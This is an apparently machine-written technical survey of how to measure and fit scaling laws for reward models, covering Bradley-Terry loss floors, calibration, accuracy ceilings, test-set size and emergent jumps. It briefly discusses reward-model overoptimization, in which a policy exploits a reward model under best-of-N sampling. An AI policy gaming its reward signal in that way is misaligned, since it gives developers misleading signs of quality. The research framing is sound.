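# Choosing metrics and functional forms for reward-model scaling laws

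## Reward models, preference data and what a scaling fit consists of

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Developers train it on records of which of two responses people preferred. They then use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for turning a language model into a chatbot. The language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

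A scaling law for reward models is a formula that relates some measure of a reward model's quality to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train several models and fit a curve to the results. The resulting formula depends on the models, the quality measure, the type of curve and whatever else changed between training runs.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

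A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label saying which was preferred. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked the more helpful reply, and the conversation continued from there. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference; the team dropped the weakest and weighted the rest equally. The first two rounds of collection yielded about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. On a sample of pairs, the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time. Labels this noisy limit how low a reward model's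 loss can go, and how high its accuracy can go, when it is evaluated against them.

Larger datasets usually come from cheaper sources. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million pairs from the forum StackExchange by sampling two answers to each question and counting the one with more net votes as preferred. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million pairs from public collections. Human annotators verified a small part, language models labelled more using the human labels as examples, and automatic filters cut the total to 26 million.

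To build the reward model itself, developers commonly start from a trained language model and replace its last layer, the one that produces words, with a layer that produces one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two competitors, then turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that people prefer a to b is

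P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative log-probability of the recorded preferences:

Loss = −average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

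A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A pair contributes 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct rankings.

The most common alternative measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, while the loss also depends on the distance between them, so doubling every score changes the loss but not the accuracy. Adding a constant to every score changes neither, because both depend only on the difference between scores. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to get the order right. That seems correct when the model only has to pick the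 best of several responses, but reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so the distances matter there too. Bai and colleagues compared score differences with the observed rate of agreement with crowdworkers. The match to the sigmoid was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

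### Measuring what happens after optimisation

Loss and accuracy are both measured on a fixed set of pairs. Some scaling studies instead optimise a policy against the reward model and measure how good the policy's responses become. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. To avoid paying human raters, researchers score the results with a separate reference reward model that stands in for human judgement, and call this score the gold reward. They measure how far optimisation has moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy.

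Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to label 100,000 pairs, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them, and optimised policies against these smaller models. For best-of-N sampling, they could calculate the KL divergence without measuring it, using the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses the design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Gao's team's labels had none of the noise found in human labels, because they always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with noisy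 labels.

### What a scaling law is

In its most common form a scaling law is a power law plus constant,

L(x) = E + A · x^(−α),

where L is the loss, x is the quantity being scaled, and E, A and α are constants that the researcher estimates from trained models. E is the level at which the curve flattens out. The difference L − E is the excess loss, and α, the exponent, sets how fast it shrinks: a tenfold increase in x multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α). On a graph with logarithmic axes the excess loss is a straight line with slope −α. Setting E to zero gives a pure power law. Researchers who measure accuracy often use a log-linear form instead, in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time x is multiplied by a fixed factor. None of these formulas follows from the way reward models work. As Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, put it, an exponent describes the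 measured model family over the fitted interval, and a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the exponent and the floor.

The practice comes from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out text fell as a pure power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Their curves implied that with a tenfold larger computing budget, the model should be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, added a constant to the curve, and concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla,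 a 70-billion-parameter model, on the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of evaluations. The two papers disagreed partly because the 2020 team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment should be at each point in training) for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

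### Why anyone wants one for reward models

A team that wants a better reward model can pay for more labels or train a larger model, and a scaling law lets it compare the two. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled sample costs 1.30 to 1.55 dollars, based on the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset, while a pair that language models both write and label costs one to two cents. Training can cost far less than human labelling. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on hardware that rents for 1.75 dollars an hour, while human annotation of the same number would cost 5,000 to 10,000 dollars. That run kept training costs down by updating only a small set of added weights. For a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 15 million forum pairs, the labels are free, so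 the expense is computing.

A modest error in the scaling exponent can change whether buying more preference data makes sense. Suppose a team has 10,000 human-labelled pairs and believes its loss follows a power law plus a constant in the number of pairs. If the exponent is 0.3, halving the loss above the constant takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many pairs, and the extra 90,000 cost 117,000 dollars at 1.30 dollars each. If the exponent is 0.1, the same improvement takes 1,024 times as many pairs and costs more than 13 million dollars.

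The shape of the curve matters as much as its slope. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and compared human with synthetic data at equal cost. On helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The best human dataset had almost no effect at those budgets and became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. Someone who fitted a curve only to the low-budget results would have dismissed the human data.

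The other use is to forecast a run that is too expensive to try. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for studying scaling in reward models, because small experiments predict the performance of larger models and so guide how to allocate resources. Aouad and colleagues consider the related question of how much optimisation a reward model trained on a given number of pairs can support before the policy stops improving.

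### The parts of a fit

Every published fit combines six choices, whether or not its authors spell them out.

| Part | What the researcher decides | Options for reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | the quantity to predict | Bradley-Terry loss, pairwise accuracy, gold reward after optimisation |
| Scaled variable | the quantity to increase | parameters, preference pairs, compute (arithmetic operations in training) |
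| Curve | the formula to fit | log-linear form, pure power law, power law plus constant |
| Fit range | the smallest and largest runs to include | from a factor of ten to a factor of several thousand |
| Recipe | everything else about training | one learning rate for all sizes, or a separately tuned one for each |
| Test set | the examples on which to compute the metric | held-out pairs from the training source, or a public benchmark |

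The researcher then has to find the constants. The usual procedure, which Hoffmann's team introduced for language models, minimises a penalty on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The penalty grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one, so a single odd run has limited influence on the fitted curve. The researcher runs an optimiser from many initial guesses and keeps the constants that give the lowest penalty.

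Readers often cannot check these choices. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, mostly about language models. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 17 released the measured scores or the trained models. Among the papers that reported the number of data points per curve, it ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Four points are very few for a curve with three free constants, because such a curve can often fit three points almost exactly whatever the true relationship is.

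### Describing points and predicting new ones

A curve describes the data if it passes close to the runs used to fit it. It predicts if it also passes close to runs left out of the fit, and it extrapolates if those runs lie outside the range of the fitted ones. Only extrapolation helps someone decide whether to pay for a larger run, yet the usual evidence for a scaling law is a graph of how closely the curve matches the runs used to fit it.

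Even the best-known scaling law can describe the runs it was fitted to much better than it predicts larger ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the 2022 Chinchilla formula to all the Chinchilla runs at a set of fixed compute budgets. It described them well, including the largest. They then fitted the formula to only the low-compute runs and used it to predict the losses of the rest, at up to 50 times the largest budget in the fit. These predictions were less accurate, and the error grew as the budgets got further from the fitted range.

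Quite different constants can describe the same points. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial dataset for which two curves came within 1% of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute required for a given loss differed by a factor of 75. A standard fitting program returns one of these curves without indicating that the other exists.

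Extrapolation does sometimes work. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for language models to small runs and found that it held for models 2 to 20 times larger. But the survey by Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can extrapolate, or on how wide a range of runs the fit should cover.

Gao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for reward models. They chose a formula for gold reward under best-of-N sampling after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the formula held up. Because the formula uses the square root of the KL divergence, this 60-fold increase in N extended the range on that scale only from 2.4 to 3.2. The test also extended the amount of optimisation, not the size of the reward model or the number of preference pairs, which are what a team would pay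 for.

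## Held-out Bradley-Terry loss and its floor

A reward model learns by minimising Bradley-Terry loss, so the same loss on held-out pairs is an obvious metric for fitting a scaling curve. But because people's labels are noisy, this loss stays above zero however large the model or dataset becomes.

### Splitting the loss in two

Take a single preference pair and suppose that a share p of people would prefer response a to response b. The reward model puts the probability at q. If one person, picked at random, labels the pair, the label favours a with probability p and costs the model −log q. Otherwise it favours b and costs −log(1 − q). The expected loss is

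−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q),

where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term is the entropy of the label, which is zero when everyone agrees and peaks at log 2 when people split evenly. The second term is the KL divergence from the true probability p to the model's probability q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaged over all pairs, the entropy is the loss floor and the divergence is the excess loss, the only part that depends on the model.

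Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a true preference probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. Their entropies are 0.325 and 0.673, so the floor is the average, about 0.499. Chance loss is log 2, or about 0.693, whatever the labels are. A reward model can therefore improve on chance by at most 0.194. A model with a loss of 0.56 has achieved about two thirds of that improvement, but it would appear to have achieved only about a fifth if we assumed the floor was zero.

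One label per pair isn't enough to determine p, but agreement between labellers gives a rough idea of the floor, because two people who label a pair independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on one sample. If both groups drew their labels from the same probabilities, the floor for that sample would lie between 0.51 and 0.56. It would be lowest if the sample mixed unanimous pairs with coin tosses, and highest if all pairs were equally contested. The two groups probably had somewhat different tastes, so these bounds are only indicative. They suggest that a reward model trained on this kind of data can improve by less than 0.2 on the loss it would get by predicting a probability of one half for every pair. The constant in a fitted curve is another estimate of the floor, but it has its own problems.

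### Labels with and without noise

With noiseless labels from a reference model, like those Gao and colleagues used, every p is 0 or 1, so the entropy of every pair is zero and so is the floor. They also tried sampling labels from that model's probabilities, but the results were noisier.

Aouad and colleagues used both kinds of label with one gold model. In the noisy version, they drew each label with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the difference in gold reward, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. That share alone implies a floor between 0.47 and 0.64. Both versions used the same prompts, responses and gold model, so the whole difference in floor comes from the labelling rule.

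The two kinds of study therefore need different curves. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the excess loss starts at 0.1 and halves with every tenfold increase in data. The measured losses are then 0.600, 0.550, 0.525 and 0.513. A pure power law fitted to the first two predicts 0.46 for the fourth, which no model could achieve. With noiseless labels, a curve that falls towards zero is at least possible.

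The loss can still level off above zero if a researcher adds data but keeps the reward model too small to represent the gold model's preferences. The constant in such a fit combines the floor with the loss caused by the model's limited size. Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and more data helped all of them only beyond that point. A power law has no flat stretch at the start, so including runs below that threshold would distort the exponent.

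Even when synthetic labels are noisy, the researcher knows the gold model's probability for every pair, and so can calculate the floor and subtract it. With human labels, the researcher has to estimate the floor from repeated labelling or from the fit.

### The same ranking can have very different losses

Consider a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If it gives its preferred response a probability of 75% every time, its loss is

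−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562.

If it ranks the pairs identically but gives its choice a probability of 95%, its loss is 0.787, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. The two cases differ only in the gap between the scores in each pair, which is 1.10 in the first and 2.94 in the second.

Making the scores too large raises the loss more than making them too small by the same factor. Starting from the 75% model, doubling every score raises the loss by 0.092, and halving every score raises it by 0.031. Small errors have little effect. For example, shrinking the scores by 17% adds only 0.003.

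A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The 75% model is calibrated, but its loss is still above the floor. In the dataset with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a model that predicted those probabilities exactly would also rank 75% of pairs correctly, but its loss would be 0.499. The 75% model's loss is 0.063 higher because it does not distinguish the clear cases from the contested ones.

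Several ordinary training choices, including the number of passes over the data, change a model's confidence but barely change its rankings. Once a model ranks a training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss on that pair by widening the gap between the two scores. On later passes, it can also fit the labels it has already seen with growing confidence, including those that went against the majority. The held-out loss may then rise while the held-out accuracy stays the same. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass, and Wang and colleagues did so for all their forum data. Gao and colleagues tested whether extra passes help. Training for four passes instead of one left the gold score after optimisation unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

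Label smoothing works in the other direction. It replaces the target probability of 1 with a target t slightly below 1. For a pair considered alone, the loss is then lowest at a finite gap of log(t/(1 − t)), which is 2.94 for t = 0.95. With a target of 1, a wider gap always lowers the training loss.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, measured the effect of smoothing on small reward models trained for one pass on about 100,000 pairs. They gave all pairs from the same source a common target between 0.9 and 1. This cut the average gap between scores to 83% of its size with ordinary labels, while accuracy fell by only 0.09 percentage points. When the targets varied from pair to pair according to how clear the preference seemed, the gap was 90% of its size with ordinary labels. Shuffling these targets among the pairs reduced it to 82%. All three cases used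 the same amount of smoothing, so reporting only the average target would not be enough to reproduce the score scale.

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, an objective with adaptive margins produced an average gap of 1.27, against 1.49 for the plain Bradley-Terry loss, although margin terms might be expected to widen the gap because they require the preferred response to lead by a set amount. The model trained with adaptive margins was also about a point less accurate, and a less accurate model should be less confident, so the narrower gap was not necessarily a fault.

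The effect of score regularisation depends on what it penalises. A penalty on the last layer's weights pulls the scores together, because the scores are proportional to those weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, instead uses a penalty on the sum of the two scores in a pair. This stops the scores drifting up or down together, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot prevent, and it can be minimised without narrowing the gap between them.

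### Refitting one temperature

To separate most of the effect of miscalibrated confidence from the quality of the ranking, the researcher divides every score by a positive number T, called the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on a separate set of labelled pairs. This leaves the accuracy unchanged. For the model that is right 75% of the time but 95% confident, the best temperature is 2.68, which brings the loss from 0.787 back to 0.562.

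The measured loss then consists of the floor, the loss added by failing to distinguish pairs properly, and the loss added by a badly chosen scale. Refitting the scale removes only the last part. It cannot bring the 75% model's loss down to 0.499, because that model has the same gap on clear and contested pairs, and dividing all the gaps by the same number leaves them equal.

Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their models on about 11,000 pairs and measured the loss on another 11,500. Label smoothing had shrunk the scores by 17%, but after the temperature was fitted, the loss was 0.515 with smoothing and 0.514 without it. They also compared five training objectives using ordinary labels. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

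| Training objective | Average score gap | Loss after refitting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.49 | 0.514 | 73.6% |
| Normalised by the distance between the responses' internal representations | 1.45 | 0.516 | 73.5% |
| Regularised sum of scores in each batch | 1.43 | 0.517 | 73.6% |
| Adaptive margins | 1.27 | 0.529 | 72.6% |
| Stronger dependence on the prompt | 1.28 | 0.531 | 72.4% |

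The two objectives with clearly higher losses also had lower accuracy, as expected once the scale of the scores no longer interferes. A team that changed its objective partway through a scaling study could still mistake a shift as large as the 0.017 spread for an effect of scaling, and refitting would not help. The raw scores also vary with the random seed. Over the three runs of the plain objective, the average gap ranged from 1.45 to 1.57, and accuracy on the full test set ranged from 74.3% to 74.9%.

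Gao and colleagues made a similar correction for a different reason. Their labels recorded which response had the higher gold reward but not by how much, so the reward models could not directly learn the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, the team rescaled each reward model's scores to minimise the loss against the gold model's probabilities.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that score individual solution steps, describes a more flexible correction, isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing function from scores to probabilities. For a scaling study, a single temperature per model seems the better default. With only one free parameter, it needs few extra pairs to fit and leaves little room to make some models look artificially better than others.

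### How well calibrated reward models are

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. An error of 0.10 means the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

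*RewardUQ* reports this measure for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on the public benchmark RewardBench. The error was typically below 0.10. These models may be better calibrated than most, because the team considered only training settings that gave an error of at most 0.05 on validation data.

A calibration error of 0.10 is large enough to affect a scaling curve. A model that is right 75% of the time but 85% confident has a loss of 0.596, which is 0.034 above the calibrated value. If the floor for human labels is around 0.51 to 0.56, this excess is a fifth to a quarter of the distance between the loss at chance and the floor.

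Calibration also appears to change with model size, whereas a constant error would shift every point on the curve by a similar amount and do limited harm. In the same study, smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and those models were slightly overconfident on pairs where their predictions were further from 0.5. Larger models were more overconfident, which, according to the study, explains their diminishing returns on its combined score for accuracy and confidence. If that pattern is general, raw loss will flatten with size earlier than the models' ability to tell good responses from bad ones, and the fitted constant will be too high.

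Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested public models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a benchmark where the model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

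Part of that correlation may come from the measure itself. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data with known values and separately corrupted the direction and the strength of preferences. A calibration error closely related to the usual one responded to both kinds of corruption, and also to merely rescaling the values. A poor calibration error therefore does not prove that a model's only problem is confidence. Comparing the loss before and after refitting a temperature is more informative, because it shows how much of the loss a change of scale can remove.

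Good calibration on ordinary held-out pairs also does not guarantee good calibration on everything a policy might write. Bai and colleagues' reward models were less well calibrated at higher scores, and optimisation pushes a policy towards those scores.

### When to fit the loss

Loss has an advantage over accuracy because it responds to changes that accuracy misses. In the dataset with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, replacing a constant prediction of 75% with the exact probabilities lowers the loss from 0.562 to 0.499 but leaves the accuracy at 75%. Loss is also the sum of a floor and an excess that cannot be negative, which gives some justification for fitting a curve with a constant term.

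These advantages hold under specific conditions. The held-out pairs should come from the same source as the training pairs, with labels from the same procedure. The training objective should stay fixed, and the temperature should be refitted for each model. Without refitting, the loss mixes ranking with confidence, and accuracy may be the safer choice.

Discarding the scale loses little that matters for training a policy. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty's weight, which developers tune anyway. Wang and colleagues divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any common multiplier. The relative distances between responses' scores matter, and rescaling all the scores by one temperature preserves them.

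Validation loss is more useful for following a trend over a wide range of model sizes than for choosing between near-identical models. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their mix of size and data, and found weak evidence for this. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared 44-million-parameter reward models trained for five passes on noiseless labels, and the small differences in their loss did not predict which ones a policy could exploit. The model with the highest loss held up under best-of-N sampling, while some with lower losses did not.

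### Why datasets cannot share a curve

Losses from different datasets have different floors, so placing them on one curve confuses label noise with model quality. A model with an excess loss of 0.06 has a total loss of 0.06 on noiseless labels and 0.56 on the example dataset. Filtering a single dataset can also change its floor. Dropping the pairs with a true probability of 0.6 from the example lowers the floor from 0.499 to 0.325 without improving any model. A team that cleans its data as it collects more, and tests each model on the latest version, could record a steep scaling curve that comes mostly from the cleaning.

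Wang and colleagues measured Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets whose labels came from checks against known answers, crowd votes, trained annotators and GPT-4. The floor should be close to zero when a correct answer settles the preference. It is higher when the preference depends on taste, so a curve may flatten simply because little excess loss remains. Losses on the test sets of subjective preferences did level off quickly, and some rose as training data increased.

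A floor can explain the levelling off but not the rise, which has to come from excess loss. The models had learned from forum votes, so as training went on they might have ranked these pairs less accurately, or equally well but with too much confidence. The raw loss would rise in either case. In a separate analysis of style's influence, the team refit a multiplier on the score differences, which lowers the loss even without a correction for style. The values from that analysis therefore do not belong on the same graph as the main curves, although they come from the same models and some of the same test sets.

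Subtracting an estimated floor from each dataset's loss would make it easier to fit one curve to all the datasets. The excess losses could still shrink at different rates, because some preferences are harder to learn than others. Each dataset therefore needs its own exponent as well as its own floor until there is evidence that a shared exponent fits them all.

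## Pairwise accuracy, its ceiling and its sampling error

Pairwise accuracy does not depend on how confident the model is, but noisy labels still limit how high it can go. Because each pair counts only as right or wrong, small gains are hard to distinguish from luck in the choice of test pairs.

### The highest accuracy the labels allow

If a share p of people prefer response a to response b, a model that scores a higher matches a randomly chosen person's label with probability p, and a model that scores b higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The best any model can do is side with the majority on every pair, so

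accuracy ceiling = average over all pairs of max(p, 1 − p).

In the dataset where half the pairs have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.6, the ceiling is 75%. A model with 70% accuracy there has covered four fifths of the distance from chance to the ceiling, but only two fifths of the distance from chance to 100%.

The rate at which annotators agree with each other is usually lower than the ceiling on accuracy. Two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% on the clear pairs and 52% on the contested ones, or 67% overall. The rate is lower because either annotator may hold the minority view, whereas the ideal model never does. A reward model with 72% accuracy on this dataset is therefore not suspicious, even though it agrees with the labels more often than two annotators agree with each other.

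An agreement rate A narrows the ceiling to a range. The ceiling equals A if every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss, and rises to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 if every pair is equally contested. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates from two well-known preference datasets, and the table lists them with the rate from Bai and colleagues. The ranges assume that everyone's labels for a given pair come from the same probabilities.

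| Preference data | Agreement | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 63% to 75% |
| Summaries (cited by Shen and colleagues) | 76% | 76% to 86% |
| Responses to general instructions (cited by Shen and colleagues) | 73% | 73% to 84% |

Agreement can be lower still. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts rating the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would. Few preference datasets keep each annotator's label, so researchers often cannot calculate an agreement rate. PRISM, for example, has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 publishes only combined scores.

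Some researchers calculate a single ceiling from agreement by assuming equal noise on every item. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning with three possible labels, uses this assumption to convert 71.7% agreement into a ceiling of 83.9%. With two labels, the same assumption gives the top of the range above, which is 0.79 for the example dataset, where the true ceiling is 0.75. *TripScore* supports its assumption by correctly predicting how often three annotators all agree. That check can't test the assumption for preference pairs, because with two labels the two-way agreement rate determines the three-way rate, whatever the mix of pairs. Testing it on preference pairs requires at least four annotators per pair, as in the MultiPref dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used.

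When each pair has several votes, the share of individual votes that match the majority overstates the ceiling, because each vote helps to decide the majority. Three people voting by coin toss would match their own majority 75% of the time on average. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, reports that one rater matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its vote counts (17.3% of pairs unanimous, 36.1% split 4–1 and 46.6% split 3–2) give 74.1% when the majority includes the rater's own vote. Leaving that vote out, and counting ties as half right, gives 60%.

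To avoid this circularity, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and scores models against the other. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the paper takes this as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, never of superhuman performance. The two approaches can give very different results. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, had fifteen listeners per pair. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of individual votes matched it, but when the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the halves' majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs.

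The ceiling also depends on how many votes go into each test label. In the example dataset, it is 0.75 when each label is a single vote, 0.81 when it is the majority of three votes and 0.84 when it is the majority of five. A team that buys more votes per pair as its dataset grows could therefore see accuracy rise even if its model hasn't improved.

### How many test pairs a comparison needs

If a model ranks a share a of n independent test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

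√(a(1 − a)/n).

With 1,000 pairs and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is ±2.8 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points takes about 34,000 pairs. If accuracy rises by one point each time the model doubles in size, a test set of 1,000 pairs cannot reliably show that any one doubling helped.

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends testing both models on the same questions and calculating the standard error from the difference on each question. Suppose two reward models get 70% and 72% of the same 1,000 pairs right. Only the better model is right on 60 pairs, only the worse one is right on 40, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 900. The paired standard error of the two-point difference is 1.0 point. Treating the two accuracies as independent would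 give 2.0 points, which would make the difference look like noise.

Testing both models on the same pairs also reduces the number of pairs a study needs. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates how many test items give an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. For a one-point difference near 70% accuracy, the usual approximation gives about 33,000 pairs per model if each model has its own pairs. If the models share pairs and differ on 10% of them, about 7,800 are enough.

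For the same reason, a scaling fit can determine the slope of a curve more precisely than its height. If every model is tested on the same pairs, an unusually easy set raises all the points by similar amounts. A standard regression treats the errors of the points as independent, so it does not account for this shared shift. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model that handles many language models and shared questions together.

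The formula above also assumes that the pairs are independent, but preference pairs often aren't. In Bai and colleagues' data, neighbouring pairs from the same conversation share most of their text. Other datasets form many pairs from several responses to one prompt. If each prompt contributes m pairs and their results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 pairs from 250 prompts with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs.

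Published error bars may be too narrow more generally. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Using a larger test set also doesn't measure the variation between training runs. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, accuracy differed by 0.6 points across three runs of the same recipe.

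### Smooth gains and sudden jumps

Accuracy counts a pair as correct when the score gap, the preferred response's score minus the other's, is above zero. If the gap on a pair grows from −2 to −0.1, the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.74, but the model still gets the pair wrong. When the gap grows from −0.1 to 0.1, the loss falls by only another 0.10, but the pair becomes correct.

Over a whole test set, the shape of the curve depends on how much the pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed and their average rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in model size. The average starts below zero, as it might if the worse responses were longer or more polished. The table compares a set of very similar pairs (standard deviation 0.2) with a varied one (standard deviation 2).

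| Average gap | Loss, similar pairs | Accuracy, similar pairs | Accuracy, varied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.32 | 0% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 1% | 40% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 99% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 100% | 69% |

The loss on the similar pairs falls steadily, while accuracy is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of scale produces a sudden step when a benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold.

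This mechanism is central to a dispute about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In three-digit addition, a standard example, accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps come from the metric. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by token edit distance, which gives partial credit for a nearly correct string, the curves became much smoother. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models' accuracy was above chance. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

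Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question the replacement metric, edit distance, because it counts 2724 as one small edit away from the correct sum, 9724, though the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on a word-unscrambling task barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was not closely correlated with exact correctness. A smooth curve for such a metric therefore doesn't show that the ability people care about improved smoothly.

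*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) kept the multiple-choice questions but scored them with better continuous metrics, namely the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

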